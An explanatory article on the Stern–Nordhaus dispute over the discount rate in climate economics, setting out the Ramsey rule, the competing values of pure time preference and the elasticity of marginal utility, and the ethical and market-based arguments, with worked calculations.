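# The Stern–Nordhaus dispute over the climate discount rate

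## The two discount rates and the formula that produces them

In the Stern–Nordhaus dispute, economists disagree over how much weight climate policy should give to damage that people will suffer decades or centuries from now. The two main figures are Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, and William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who has worked since the early 1990s on a computer model named DICE. DICE combines simple models of the world economy and the climate, which makes it an integrated assessment model. Stern's team used another model of this kind, Chris Hope's PAGE2002.

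In both models, economic activity produces emissions, emissions raise temperatures, and higher temperatures reduce what people can consume. But the models led to very different policy advice. Stern wanted governments to hold greenhouse gases at about 550 parts per million of CO2-equivalent, a unit that converts other gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. The level at the time was about 430, up from 280 before the Industrial Revolution. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2007) estimated that this target required cutting emissions by about 3% every year, more or less from the start. Nordhaus and most other modellers favoured a "climate policy ramp", with modest cuts at first and much deeper ones later. On that path, concentrations would pass 600 parts per million within a century and warming would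 eventually exceed 3°C. The carbon prices under the two programmes differed by a factor of about ten.

Weitzman thought Stern had leaned towards high estimates of damage and low estimates of the cost of preventing it. But he attributed most of the disagreement to the discount rate, which he called the biggest uncertainty in the economics of climate change.

### Present value

Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents losses later. To compare the two, economists convert each later loss into a present value, the amount that would grow to equal the loss by the time it occurs if it grew at the discount rate from today. With continuous compounding, a loss of D dollars in t years has a present value of D × e^(−rt), where r is the yearly discount rate.

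The choice of r makes little difference over a few years, but over a century it can outweigh everything else. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave an example in its mid-1990s *Summary for Policymakers* on the economic and social side of the problem. Damage of $1,000 a hundred years away has a present value of $370 at a rate of 1% and $7.60 at 5%. The calculation requires converting every effect of warming into an equivalent amount of consumption. The IPCC warned that this might be impossible in practice or ethically objectionable for some losses outside the market.

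The rate r is the consumption discount rate, which applies to goods or the dollars that buy them. A separate rate, δ, applies to welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. It is called pure time preference, and it is the yearly rate at which future welfare gets less weight only because it is later. Someone who thinks hardship in 2106 matters exactly as much as hardship in 2006 has a δ of zero, but can still discount a dollar lost in 2106 because the person who loses it will probably be richer and miss it less.

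### The Ramsey rule

A short derivation links the two rates. Suppose an extra dollar raises a person's welfare in proportion to c^(−η), where c is the person's consumption. The exponent η, the elasticity of marginal utility, determines how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Doubling consumption halves that value if η = 1 and quarters it if η = 2.

Now let consumption per person grow at a steady yearly rate g. After t years it has multiplied by e^(gt), so an extra dollar at that date brings only e^(−ηgt) times the welfare that it brings today. If welfare also loses weight at the rate δ, a further factor of e^(−δt) applies. The product of the two factors is e^(−(δ + ηg)t), which is the present-value formula with

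r = δ + ηg.

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. Ramsey's generation thought growth came from accumulating capital. Because returns to capital diminish, growth on that view falls to zero in the long run, and r falls to δ. Weitzman notes that later growth theory, in which technical progress raises consumption indefinitely, gave the term ηg a lasting place in the formula.

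One problem with the rule is that the same η governs trade-offs between poorer and richer generations, aversion to risk, and aversion to inequality among people alive at the same time, so choosing a value for one purpose sets it for the others. Another is that the derivation assumes growth is known and the damage is small relative to total consumption. Weitzman argued that a climate catastrophe, even an unlikely one, violates those assumptions.

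Both sides accepted the formula. They filled it in differently:

| | Stern Review | DICE-2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Consumption growth (g) | 1.3% | about 2% |
| Growth term (ηg) | 1.3% | about 4% |
| Consumption discount rate (r) | 1.4% | about 5.5% |

Stern's 0.1% is an allowance for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that DICE would match market returns. The growth rate comes from a projection rather than a value judgment, and it is not constant. According to Resources' *Ethics and Discounting Global Warming Damages*, growth in Stern's modelling averaged about 1.3% but varied between regions and across many thousands of model runs. DICE also computes growth period by period, and the 2% in the table is the growth rate implied by a 5.5% discount rate.

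In the first versions of DICE, Nordhaus set δ at 3% and η at 1, and in a version from around 2000 he let δ start at 3% and decline slowly. In 2007 he cut δ to 1.5%, much closer to Stern's value, but he also doubled η to 2, so his discount rate did not fall. If growth is 1.5% a year, the original pair and the 2007 pair both give r = 4.5%. If growth is 2%, the original pair gives 5% and the 2007 pair gives 5.5%.

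### Splitting the gap

Damage of $1 trillion that will occur in 100 years has a present value of about $247 billion at Stern's 1.4% and about $4 billion, or one-sixtieth as much, at 5.5%.

Most of that shrinkage comes from the assumption that future people will be richer, not from pure time preference. With growth of 2% a year, people a century from now consume about 7.4 times as much as people today. At η = 2, an extra dollar is worth about one fifty-fifth as much to them, which reduces the trillion to $18 billion before δ is applied. A δ of 1.5% then reduces it to $4 billion. On Stern's figures, people in a century are about 3.7 times as rich, and with η = 1 the trillion falls to $273 billion. His δ of 0.1% reduces that to $247 billion.

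The two discount rates differ by 4.1 percentage points. The famous contrast in pure time preference, 0.1% versus 1.5%, accounts for 1.4 of these points, or about a third of the difference. The other 2.7 points come from η and g.

There is no unique way to divide the 2.7 points between η and g, because the two are multiplied together. Raising η from 1 to 2 adds 1.3 points at Stern's growth rate, which leaves 1.4 for growth, or 2.0 points at the growth rate in DICE, which leaves 0.7. Either way, η contributes roughly as much as δ or more, and between a sixth and a third of the total gap between the two discount rates comes from different forecasts of economic growth.

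Weitzman had a neat way of showing what η does. He imagined a choice whether to give up 1% of world output now in order to prevent a loss of 5% of output a century from now, which is roughly how he read Stern's own figures for costs and damages. A loss that is a fixed share of output grows along with the economy, so growth partly offsets discounting and the rate that matters is r − g. By the Ramsey rule,

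r − g = δ + (η − 1)g.

When η = 1, the last term is zero, so only δ remains, however fast the world economy grows. With δ at 0.1%, the benefits are about 4.5 times the costs. Weitzman complained that this was "stacking the deck". For comparison, he used values he considered conventional, a "trio of twos" with δ = 2%, η = 2 and g = 2%. These give r = 6% and reduce the benefits to about a tenth of the costs.

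In Weitzman's formula, if Stern keeps η = 1 but adopts Nordhaus's δ of 1.5%, the ratio of benefits to costs is about 1.1, and the project still narrowly passes. If he keeps his own δ of 0.1% but adopts η = 2 and growth of 2%, the ratio is about 0.6 and the project fails. The narrow pass shouldn't carry much weight, because either of two corrections would turn it into a fail. Weitzman thought the 1% cost too low by perhaps a factor of two, and most studies of the time put damages a century out at between zero and 3% of output. Still, the argument about δ alone leaves out η, which affects the result at least as much.

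### Prescriptive and descriptive approaches

Economists had a similar argument in the early 1990s. In his 1992 book *The Economics of Global Warming*, William Cline set δ at zero, η at 1.5 and growth at 1%. This gave him r = 1.5%, almost exactly the rate Stern reached fourteen years later, and like Stern he argued for aggressive cuts in emissions. Nordhaus, using the first DICE model, found that modest cuts were best. Pure time preference accounted for more of the disagreement then than in 2006, because Cline and Nordhaus were three percentage points apart on δ, while Cline's higher η narrowed the gap between their discount rates.

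Cline then joined Kenneth Arrow, Karl-Göran Mäler, Mohan Munasinghe, Ray Squitieri and Joseph Stiglitz to write the chapter on discounting for the IPCC's 1996 report. The six did not agree on a rate. Arrow later recalled that talking with his co-authors had been very clarifying, "if only by way of disagreement". They produced a classification, and economists have used its labels ever since.

In the prescriptive approach, the analyst asks what rate a society ought to apply to the interests of later generations, argues for values of δ and η on moral grounds, and computes r from these and a forecast of growth. In the descriptive approach, the analyst chooses δ and η so that the model reproduces the rates that savers and investors actually apply. The argument for the descriptive approach is opportunity cost. Money not spent on cutting emissions could go into projects that earn the market return,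 and the proceeds could raise the consumption of the same future people.

The IPCC has published different ranges for the two approaches. When it restated the chapter's findings in its next assessment, in 2001, it gave about 2–3% after inflation for the prescriptive approach and at least 6% for the descriptive one, with some observed rates much higher. The 1996 policymakers' summary gave lower ranges of 0.5–3% for rates built up from time preference and growth, and 3–6% for market returns. The upper ranges probably differ because the summary's figures are for long-term, risk-free public investments, while the 2001 figures include the everyday decisions of private savers and investors, many of whom demand higher returns. Stern's 1.4% is within the summary's prescriptive range but below the 2001 range. The DICE rate of 5.5% is near the top of the summary's market range and slightly below the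 2001 minimum of 6%.

The division of discounting approaches into "prescriptive" and "descriptive" was still standard when the dispute over Stern's review began, and the IPCC repeated it in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007). Commentators classed Stern's approach as prescriptive and most earlier climate modelling, including Nordhaus's, as descriptive. These labels are roughly right, but J. Paul Kelleher considers two categories too few. In *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, he distinguishes five approaches to the discount rate, rejects two, and argues that the other three are to some degree compatible. If he is right, some people on opposite sides of the debate were answering different questions.

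Ethical reasoning and market evidence can each produce a high or low discount rate under the Ramsey rule, although the labels suggest that the first leads to a low rate and the second to a high one. Weitzman, for example, considered the combination δ = 0, η = 3 and g = 2% reasonable. An economist could adopt it on purely moral grounds, by weighting future and present welfare equally and caring strongly about inequality between poorer and richer generations. The resulting discount rate is 6%, higher than the one in DICE.

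## Ethical arguments for and against a near-zero rate

Stern's argument for δ = 0.1% starts from the premise that a given amount of welfare counts equally, whoever enjoys it and whenever they live. On this view, someone's date of birth is no better a reason to discount their welfare than their place of birth. People may be impatient for their own pleasures, but that gives them no reason to count other people's welfare for less because those people live later. Stern accepted only one reason to give future welfare less weight, which is that the future people may never exist, because a meteorite or a nuclear war could wipe out humanity first.

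On this view δ is the yearly probability of extinction, so humanity's chance of surviving t years is e^(−δt), and expected welfare at that date shrinks by the same factor. In *Discounting climate change*, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta (2008) credits the result to Menahem Yaari, who showed in 1965 that a planner can account for the risk of extinction by discounting welfare at the extinction rate and otherwise ignoring it.

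Stern published a table showing that humanity has a 90.5% chance of surviving a century if the annual risk of extinction is 0.1%, and a 22.3% chance if it is 1.5%. He called the 0.1% risk high, since it implies almost a one-in-ten chance of extinction within a hundred years, so 1.5% isn't credible as an estimate of extinction risk.

Stern's table treats the discount rate as an annual extinction risk, so a rate of 1.5% gives humanity a 22.3% chance of surviving a century. Nordhaus never offered his 1.5% as an extinction risk. The 22.3% can also be a moral weight, meaning that welfare a century from now counts for 22.3% as much as welfare today. Stern's only argument against someone who thinks the living may favour themselves to that degree is his premise about fairness, because the table covers only extinction risk.

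### Self-regard and other rival principles

Kenneth Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, found the premise behind a near-zero rate reasonable but still chose a δ of about 1%. As an example of governments acting on that premise, he cited nuclear waste rules that require a very small chance of a leak over ten thousand years, which make sense only if regulators hardly discount at all.

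An argument from the economist Tjalling Koopmans changed Arrow's mind. In Arrow's version, an economy produces the same perishable goods every year, so nobody can save. Then only the first generation gets a chance to invest, and each unit it gives up yields a small extra flow of goods forever. If δ is zero, the first generation's loss is finite while the gains go to infinitely many later generations, so however much it has already given up, it should give up more. Arrow thought no acceptable morality could require this.

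This argument rules out a δ of exactly zero but doesn't determine how far above zero δ has to be. As Dasgupta notes, very low values satisfy Koopmans's axioms. Arrow therefore added that very large sacrifices are unacceptable even when they fall short of everything. He tentatively chose a δ of 1%, which, with η = 1.5 and growth of 1.2% to 2%, gave a consumption discount rate between just under 3% and about 4%.

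Arrow also defended favouring the present on moral grounds. He argued that each generation is an end in itself as well as a means to the welfare of its successors, so it may give its own welfare extra weight. This argument doesn't depend on special duties to children or grandchildren. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler had already argued that morality doesn't always require people to be fully impartial.

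On this view there is a single drop in weight, between the present generation and everyone who comes later, so people in 2300 count as much as people in 2150. A constant δ of 1% instead gives people in 2300 less than a quarter of the weight of people in 2150. Arrow connected the two by treating saving as a game between generations, in which each generation decides only what to pass on to the next, which will favour itself in turn. He concluded that the outcome is roughly the path that a constant discount rate would produce. His conclusion is about how generations will behave when they can't bind their successors, and it gives no reason to think that people in 2300 matter less than people in 2150.

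Dasgupta objected on different grounds that permission to favour oneself belongs to private life, and that public officials shouldn't let personal interests affect their judgment. For example, a minister may put her own children first at home but not in climate policy. This objection isn't decisive, because the agent in Arrow's argument is a whole generation, and officials act on behalf of the people who are alive.

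Nordhaus, in his 2007 review of Stern's report, complained that Stern had picked one ethical theory, utilitarianism, which adds up welfare across generations. He listed several others. A generation might have a duty to leave its successors at least as much capital as it inherited, counting nature and knowledge along with machines. Society might instead follow the philosopher John Rawls and make the poorest generation as well off as possible. It might take precautions against the worst possible path, for example by stockpiling grain and vaccines. It might also value ecosystems for their own sake.

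These theories have different implications for climate policy. If growth continues, the present generation is the poorest, so under the Rawlsian rule people today should consume more. The precautionary rule could require stronger climate protection than Stern did. Nordhaus's list is a fair objection to treating Stern's framework as the only respectable one, but none of the theories on it leads to a δ of 1.5%. The Rawlsian rule corresponds to an infinite η in the Ramsey framework and doesn't concern δ.

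Weitzman objected to the method as well as the number. He called it paternalistic to set δ by philosophical principle when people show a preference for the present in their own saving. The Oxford philosopher John Broome argues in *Philosophy protects the climate* (2025) that decisions about climate change involve value judgments, which belong to moral philosophy even when economists make them through cost–benefit analysis. Dasgupta took a position between the two. He couldn't justify a δ much above zero himself, but he thought social ethics has to be partly democratic, so analysts should also show the results for citizens who remain unpersuaded.

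### The wrinkle experiment

Nordhaus also tested the near-zero rate by its consequences. He imagined that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will reduce consumption by 0.1% forever, starting in 2200. He calculated that, with Stern's values, people today should make a one-time payment of up to 56% of one year's world consumption to remove it.

A simplified calculation shows where such a large number comes from. The loss is a fixed share of consumption, so at η = 1 only δ matters. The discounted sum of the losses, starting about 200 years from now, is

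0.001 × e^(−0.001 × 200) / 0.001 = e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82,

or about 82% of a year's consumption. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years on average. Losing 0.1% of consumption for 1,000 years adds up to one full year's consumption, and the 18% chance that humanity dies out before 2200 brings this down to 82%.

Each percentage point of consumption that people give up today hurts more than the last because they are poorer, but the simplification treats every point as equally painful. With η = 1, giving up a share x of consumption reduces welfare by −ln(1 − x). Setting this loss equal to 0.82 gives x = 56%, Nordhaus's figure.

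With Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% and η of 2, and Stern's growth rate of 1.3%, the relevant rate, δ + (η − 1)g, is 2.8%. The same formula then gives 0.001 × e^(−5.6) / 0.028, or about 0.013% of one year's consumption.

If Stern adopts Nordhaus's δ and keeps η = 1, the justified payment falls to about 0.33% of a year's consumption. If he keeps his own δ and adopts η = 2, it falls to about 0.43%. Either change removes nearly all of the sacrifice. Raising η also directly addresses what seems wrong in the example, that people today would give up more than half of a year's consumption for people about 13 times as rich.

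The extinction reading also makes the answer to the wrinkle experiment, with η = 1, depend almost entirely on a guess about human survival over thousands of years. Stern thought a 0.1% risk was high. If the true risk is 0.01%, the discount rate falls only from 1.4% to 1.31%, which hardly affects discounting over a century, but the justified payment rises from 56% to more than 99.9% of a year's consumption. Even at 0.1%, half of the total comes from losses after about 2890. No climate forecast can establish a loss that far ahead, so the experiment has little bearing on any real policy. But as a test of the welfare formula, it is a serious problem for combining η = 1 with a δ near zero.

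### How much should a generation save?

The saving objection applies the same values to a more familiar decision. In the simplest growth model, yearly output is a fixed proportion r of society's wealth. If people save a share s of output, wealth and consumption both grow at the rate sr. Putting g = sr into the Ramsey rule gives the best saving rate:

s = (r − δ) / (ηr).

If δ is zero, the optimal saving rate reduces to 1/η. Arrow used this version, which goes back to Ramsey. The estimates available to him put η at 1.5 or less, so a society that treats generations equally should save at least two-thirds of its income. He called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain". Stern's η of 1 implies an even higher rate. Weitzman calculated a saving rate of about 100% and treated the result as a reductio ad absurdum. Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, assumed a return of 4% and calculated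 a rate of 97.5%, at a time when Britain was saving about 15% of GDP.

The formula gives these saving rates at a return of 4%:

| | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1% | 97.5% | 65.0% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| δ = 1% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| δ = 1.5% | 62.5% | 41.7% | 31.3% | 20.8% |

Arrow's δ of 1% doesn't solve the problem he raised. Combined with his own η of 1.5, it still implies that people should save half their income. Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% and η of 2 lower the rate to 31%, which is still about twice what Britain saved. If even Nordhaus's values imply too much saving, the model is probably partly at fault.

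That was Stern's reply. He said that the near-100% rate was a feature of a very artificial model, and that richer models bring it down. When technical progress raises incomes anyway, later generations get richer without extra saving by the present one. Extra capital also earns diminishing returns. In a standard textbook model with both features, where capital earns a third of all income and 5% of it wears out each year, the best long-run saving rate is

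s = ⅓ × (g + 5%) / (r + 5%),

where r again comes from the Ramsey rule. Stern's values give about 33%, and Nordhaus's, with growth of 2%, give about 22%. These figures include replacing worn-out capital. So Stern's values still call for more saving than Nordhaus's, but nobody has to starve.

The economist Brad DeLong also criticised Dasgupta for leaving out technical progress, in a November 2006 blog post titled "Partha Dasgupta Makes a Mistake". Dasgupta answered that he had counted skills, knowledge and natural assets as wealth, and so had already treated any rise in productivity as the result of investment. He agreed that the model was artificial and said this was the point of using it, because nobody can see which parameter drives the results of a large climate model.

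The second half of that answer is better than the first. If wealth includes skills and knowledge, spending on education and research is saving too, and Britain's 15% is the wrong figure to compare with 97.5%. The remaining objection is that Stern's values call for more saving than most people would think reasonable. The near-100% figure depends on a model in which all growth comes from saving.

### Inequality and the choice of η

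In his 2006 comments, Dasgupta had "little problem" with Stern's δ of 0.1% but objected to his choice of η. He thought it odd that Stern was so egalitarian about when people live yet indifferent to how rich they are.

At η = 1, a 1% rise in a person's consumption has the same social value whether that person is rich or poor. An extra $3.60 a year for someone living on $360 counts as much as an extra $360 for someone living on $36,000. Dasgupta calculated that at η = 2, a 1% loss to the poorer of these two people is as bad as a 50% loss to the richer one. At η = 3, it is as bad as a 93% loss. He expected some readers to find even the η = 2 trade-off too extreme, but he didn't rely on this test, because views about transfers between living people also reflect worries about incentives. He found the saving rates more persuasive and suggested an η between 2 and 4.

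Someone who objects to large sacrifices for richer descendants could raise either δ or η, since both raise the discount rate when consumption is growing. But only η reflects concern about inequality. If consumption is going to fall, a higher η lowers the discount rate, because later generations will be poorer and need the money more. With δ = 0, η = 2 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, the rate is −2%. A higher δ would still raise the rate, giving less weight to people who will be worse off. This is a good reason to put the concern about richer descendants into η and leave δ near zero.

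Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote widely on climate policy, had pointed out that rich countries give very little foreign aid, which is hard to square with the strong aversion to inequality that a high η implies. He asked why countries that want to help the poor would help future people, who will probably be richer, instead of those alive now. Dasgupta replied that rich countries are responsible for much of the warming, while present poverty has many causes they can't control, such as bad government. He admitted that this argument was far from airtight. He also pointed out that rich countries redistribute much more at home than abroad. In 1976 Stern had inferred an η of 2 from British income tax rates, twice the value he chose thirty years later.

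Dasgupta also accused Stern of inconsistency, because Stern had taken η from estimates of consumer behaviour but turned to philosophers instead when choosing δ. If behaviour is the right guide to η, later British evidence counts against Stern's value of 1. *Non identical quadruplets* (2015) combines estimates from four methods, including one based on income taxes and one on reported well-being. Its best estimate is 1.5, and the confidence intervals exclude 1.

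Raising η from 1 to Dasgupta's range greatly increases the discount rate. With Stern's δ and growth rate, an η of 2 gives 2.7%, and an η of 4 gives 5.3%, almost the rate in DICE.

A high η can also support strong climate policy, because it gives great weight to outcomes in which warming leaves people poor. The calculation leaves these out by assuming steady growth. Dasgupta said that raising η could justify spending either more or less than Stern's 1% of GDP, depending on whether those dangers outweigh expected growth. Stern (2008), in *The Economics of Climate Change*, put risk on a global scale at the core of the problem, and a higher η could strengthen his case by giving that risk more weight. Dasgupta complained that the Review had published no runs with other values of η to settle the question. Stern's team added some in a postscript, which Weitzman called halfhearted.

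## What market returns can and cannot settle

Nordhaus's case for a higher discount rate rests on opportunity cost. If schools, factories or medical research earn 6% a year and emissions cuts earn 2%, people a century from now would gain more from the first kind of spending. On this view, governments should cut emissions only until the return on the last cut equals the return available elsewhere. The argument applies however much a government cares about future people, because they would receive the higher return.

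In his 2007 review, Nordhaus cited returns after inflation of 6.6% on US corporate capital and 2.4% on 20-year Treasury bonds. He fitted δ and η in DICE to a benchmark of about 6%.

A single market return can't determine both δ and η. Suppose consumption grows by 1.3% a year and the market return is 4%. The Ramsey rule fits if δ = 0 and η is about 3, and it fits equally well if δ = 2.7% and η = 1. So market returns give no reason to prefer a δ of 1.5% to a δ of zero, as long as η changes to compensate. Nordhaus accepted this and also ran DICE with δ = 0.1% and η = 3.

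The two pairs give the same discount rate only when consumption grows at 1.3% a year. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, the first would give a negative rate and the second a positive one, and returns recorded in a growing economy can't show which pair is right.

### The fiscal experiment

Nordhaus illustrated the opportunity-cost argument with a thought experiment about fiscal policy. Suppose people today accept the large sacrifice that Stern's values call for. They could spend the money on early, deep cuts in emissions, or they could follow the gradual policy ramp and put the rest into ordinary investment. An emissions cut that barely breaks even at Stern's 1.4% discount rate returns about $4 per dollar after a century, while a dollar invested at 6% grows to about $403. Early deep cuts would therefore leave later generations poorer than ordinary investment would.

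This works only if somebody makes the alternative investment and later owners keep reinvesting the earnings. To see how much depends on that, take Stern's 1.4% as the right rate for comparing consumption at different dates. The return that a dollar of emissions cuts must then bring after 100 years depends on what the dollar would otherwise have done:

| Alternative use of the dollar | Return needed after 100 years |
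|---|---|
| Consumption | $4 |
| Capital earning 6%, whose owners spend the earnings each year | $17 |
| Capital earning 6%, whose owners reinvest everything for a century | $403 |

Nordhaus's experiment assumes the case in the last row. But a carbon tax would reduce consumption as well as investment. Suppose it reduced them in the ratio of British consumption to saving at the time, about 85 to 15, and owners spent their earnings. The required return would then be about $6.

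In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) give a general rule for evaluating a project. The analyst traces how the project changes consumption and investment, converts any lost investment into the consumption it would have produced, and discounts everything at the consumption discount rate. Opportunity cost is therefore counted among the project's costs and doesn't set the discount rate. Under this rule, the same wind farm can pass or fail depending on whether the government funds it with bonds, an income tax or a sales tax.

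Nordhaus could answer that a government can make the investment itself by running a surplus and building up a fund. But its successors would have to leave the fund alone for a century, and there is little reason to expect that if, as Arrow suggests, generations can't bind one another. Emissions cuts aren't entirely secure either, since a later generation can burn the coal that this one left in the ground.

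Money might also be a poor substitute for what warming destroys. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (Dietz, Anderson and colleagues, 2007), a reply to critics, Stern's team argued that as people get richer and nature deteriorates, they will pay more and more for what remains of it, so a plan to invest now and "buy down" the damage later will probably fail. Weitzman thought air conditioners and sea walls could offset mild warming fairly cheaply, but he found it hard to imagine any investment that would make up for lost ecosystems and species.

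Heal (2008), in *Climate Economics*, credits the economist Duncan Foley with pointing out that the economy's present path is inefficient because emitters don't pay for the damage they do. In principle, then, some change would make everyone better off. People today could cut emissions and invest less in ordinary capital, such as machines, while keeping their own consumption unchanged. Their descendants would inherit less of that capital but a better climate. Foley's argument shows that some cuts require no sacrifice from people alive today, though cuts as deep as Stern's might.

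### Missing markets and conflicting rates

Nordhaus also objected to Stern's method on political grounds. He accused the Review of "Government House utilitarianism", an allusion to colonial governors who decided what was good for the people they ruled. Market returns at least reflect choices people have made for themselves.

Kelleher and Wagner (2018), in *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics*, report Broome's answer to a similar complaint from Weitzman. Broome says that citizens in a democracy argue as well as vote, and that an economist who defends a value of δ is contributing to the argument. On this view, Stern has a right to propose a value but no authority to impose it. Kelleher and Wagner add that economists who take δ and η from markets have already made a choice of principle. The welfare function behind the Ramsey rule adds up welfare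 across dates, which requires assumptions that people's actual preferences often violate.

The people who will suffer most from climate change can't take part in today's markets. Dietz and colleagues wrote that no market reveals how a generation values collective action to protect people living a hundred or more years later. Parents do save for their children, so prices include some concern for the future. Millner and Heal model a chain of such parents, each of whom cares about the next generation's welfare. In their model, a planner who also counts each later generation in its own right is more patient than the market, even if markets work perfectly. Someone who thinks a government should answer only to living citizens can reject the extra weight this planner gives to later generations.

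Markets are imperfect, and climate change is itself a market failure. According to Heal, the consumption discount rate equals the return on capital only if several conditions hold, including no uncorrected pollution, perfect foresight over all future time and no taxes that separate the two rates. A factory owner's return leaves out the damage from the factory's emissions. A carbon tax could correct this and would lower the private return, but Millner and Heal show that nobody can work out the right tax from current prices. The right tax depends on how heavily society weighs future damage, which the market return was supposed to settle.

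Using market returns also requires choosing which one to use. Dietz and colleagues noted that British 50-year index-linked bonds were paying about 0.5% after inflation, while some shorter investments earned 15% or 20%. The British government required a return of 3.5% on its own projects, falling over the long term, and the US government required 7%.

Almost none of these rates covers a century. The best market evidence for periods that long comes from property in Britain and Singapore, where buyers can own a home outright or buy a lease that may run for hundreds of years. The difference in price between a home owned outright and a similar one on a 100-year lease is what buyers will pay for its use after the lease ends. Millner and Heal report that Stefano Giglio and colleagues used such differences to estimate a rate of 2.6% for payoffs more than 100 years away, although property earned about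 6% on average. Property has its own risks, so 2.6% may not be the right rate for climate policy. But it is less than half of Nordhaus's benchmark, and it comes from the kind of evidence he wanted economists to use.

### Averaging discount factors

Weitzman, who thought Stern's rate much too low, also argued that economists were far less sure of the right rate than they admitted. If the correct rate is equally likely to be 6% or Stern's 1.4%, the analyst needs to average the present values of the loss at each rate, not the rates themselves. A loss of $1,000 in a century has a present value of about $2.50 at 6% and $247 at 1.4%. The average is about $125, which corresponds to a rate of about 2%, compared with 3.7% from averaging the two rates.

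In general, if the rate rᵢ has probability pᵢ, the effective rate for a payoff in t years is

r(t) = −ln(Σ pᵢe^(−rᵢt)) / t.

The effective discount rate starts at the average of the possible rates and falls towards the lowest, because compounding shrinks present values to almost nothing in the high-rate cases. In this example, the effective rate is 3.4% at 10 years, 2.1% at 100 years and 1.6% at 300 years.

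Heal accepted the mathematics but doubted that economists who disagree about a rate should behave as if they were drawing one at random. A panel that advised the US Environmental Protection Agency, and included both Nordhaus and Weitzman, took up this doubt in *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context?* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2012). The panel agreed that analysts may assign probabilities to different states of the economy, but shouldn't derive those probabilities from experts' disagreements about preferences. That undercuts the 2% figure, because different growth forecasts account for less than a third of the gap between 6% and 1.4%, and the rest comes from δ and η.

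Averaging over growth rates alone still lowers the discount rate. With Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% and η of 2, steady growth of 2% gives a rate of 5.5%. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3% for the whole century, the effective rate is about 4.2%. This effect depends on growth staying high or low for a long time. The panel found that independent yearly shocks make little difference.

A declining discount rate can change climate policy greatly. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) compares estimates of the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from one more ton of emissions. A constant rate of 7.28%, plus an allowance for population growth, gives $9.80 per ton of carbon, or $2.70 per ton of CO2. A rate that starts at 7.28% and declines gives $145 per ton of carbon, or about $40 per ton of CO2. The increase is large partly because the starting rate is high.

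### Safe returns and risky returns

Weitzman used round figures of 1% for the return on short-term Treasury bills and 7% for the return on shares. Shares pay more because they do badly in bad times, when people most need the money. So the right rate for cutting emissions depends on how the benefits vary with the economy. If they are largest when the economy is booming, emissions cuts resemble shares and should earn 7%. If they are unrelated to the state of the economy, the Treasury bill rate of 1% applies.

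Most climate models, including the one Stern used, treat damage as a percentage of output. Avoided damage then rises and falls with the economy, which implies the 7% rate. Weitzman thought modellers had adopted this assumption largely by historical accident. Warming mainly threatens what he called "outdoor" activities, such as farming, coastal recreation and the enjoyment of nature, while future growth will depend mostly on technical progress in "indoor" ones, such as computing and medicine. He therefore tried giving each return half the weight:

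−ln(0.5e^(−0.07 × 100) + 0.5e^(−0.01 × 100)) / 100 ≈ 1.7%.

He didn't defend the half-weight as an estimate, but the low result doesn't depend on it. Even if shares get 90% of the weight, the formula gives a discount rate of only 3.3% over a century.

The gap between the two returns also creates trouble for anyone who wants to infer δ and η from markets. When growth varies randomly around an average μ with standard deviation σ, the standard theory gives

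safe return = δ + ημ − ½η²σ²

extra return on shares = ησ².

With both μ and σ at 2% and η = 2, shares should earn only about 0.1 percentage points more than safe assets. The actual gap is about 6 points. To match it, η must be 0.06 / 0.02² = 150, and a safe return of 1% then requires δ to be 151% a year. Matching both returns therefore produces absurd values for δ and η, while matching only one leaves them undetermined. Nordhaus's calibration avoids the absurd values only by leaving out the safe return.

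Some economists respond by changing the model to use Epstein–Zin preferences, which have separate parameters for aversion to risk and willingness to shift consumption over time. Normally, η controls both. Kelleher and Wagner note that this change sometimes brings market-based discount rates close to those derived from ethics.

### Insurance against catastrophe

Shares may earn high returns because investors fear rare disasters that don't appear in the historical data. Weitzman thought the same fear was a stronger reason for climate action than Stern's discount rate. He inferred from the IPCC's 2007 projections that there was roughly a 3% chance of more than 6°C of further warming within a century. He argued that economists should treat emissions cuts mainly as insurance against such outcomes, and less as a way of shifting consumption from one generation to another.

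Weitzman's argument concerns an extra dollar that is certain to arrive in the future. If growth follows a normal distribution with a known average and spread, the dollar's expected value is finite. But people have to estimate the average and spread from limited evidence, so they should give extreme outcomes a higher probability. In his example, worse disasters are less likely, but they leave people poorer and so make the dollar more valuable. The probability falls more slowly than the value rises, which makes the expected value infinite.

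Weitzman's argument gives a reason to worry about extreme warming, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on insurance against it, and he didn't propose spending an infinite amount. He said that the importance of the result in a particular case depends on how far other knowledge limits the chance of disaster. He advised steadily increasing emissions cuts and researching both early warning signs and emergency measures, such as reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere. For ordinary discounting, he suggested a rate of 2–4%, between Stern's rate and those of most of Stern's critics. He left open whether Stern might prove "right for the wrong reasons".

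Dietz and colleagues replied that Stern had been right for the right reasons, because the case for strong action needs both ethics and risk. They used PAGE2002 to estimate the cost of unchecked climate change, expressed as an equivalent permanent loss of consumption:

| | Best guesses only | Full range of risks |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 1.5%, η = 2 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| δ = 0.1%, η = 1 | 3.5% | 10.9% |

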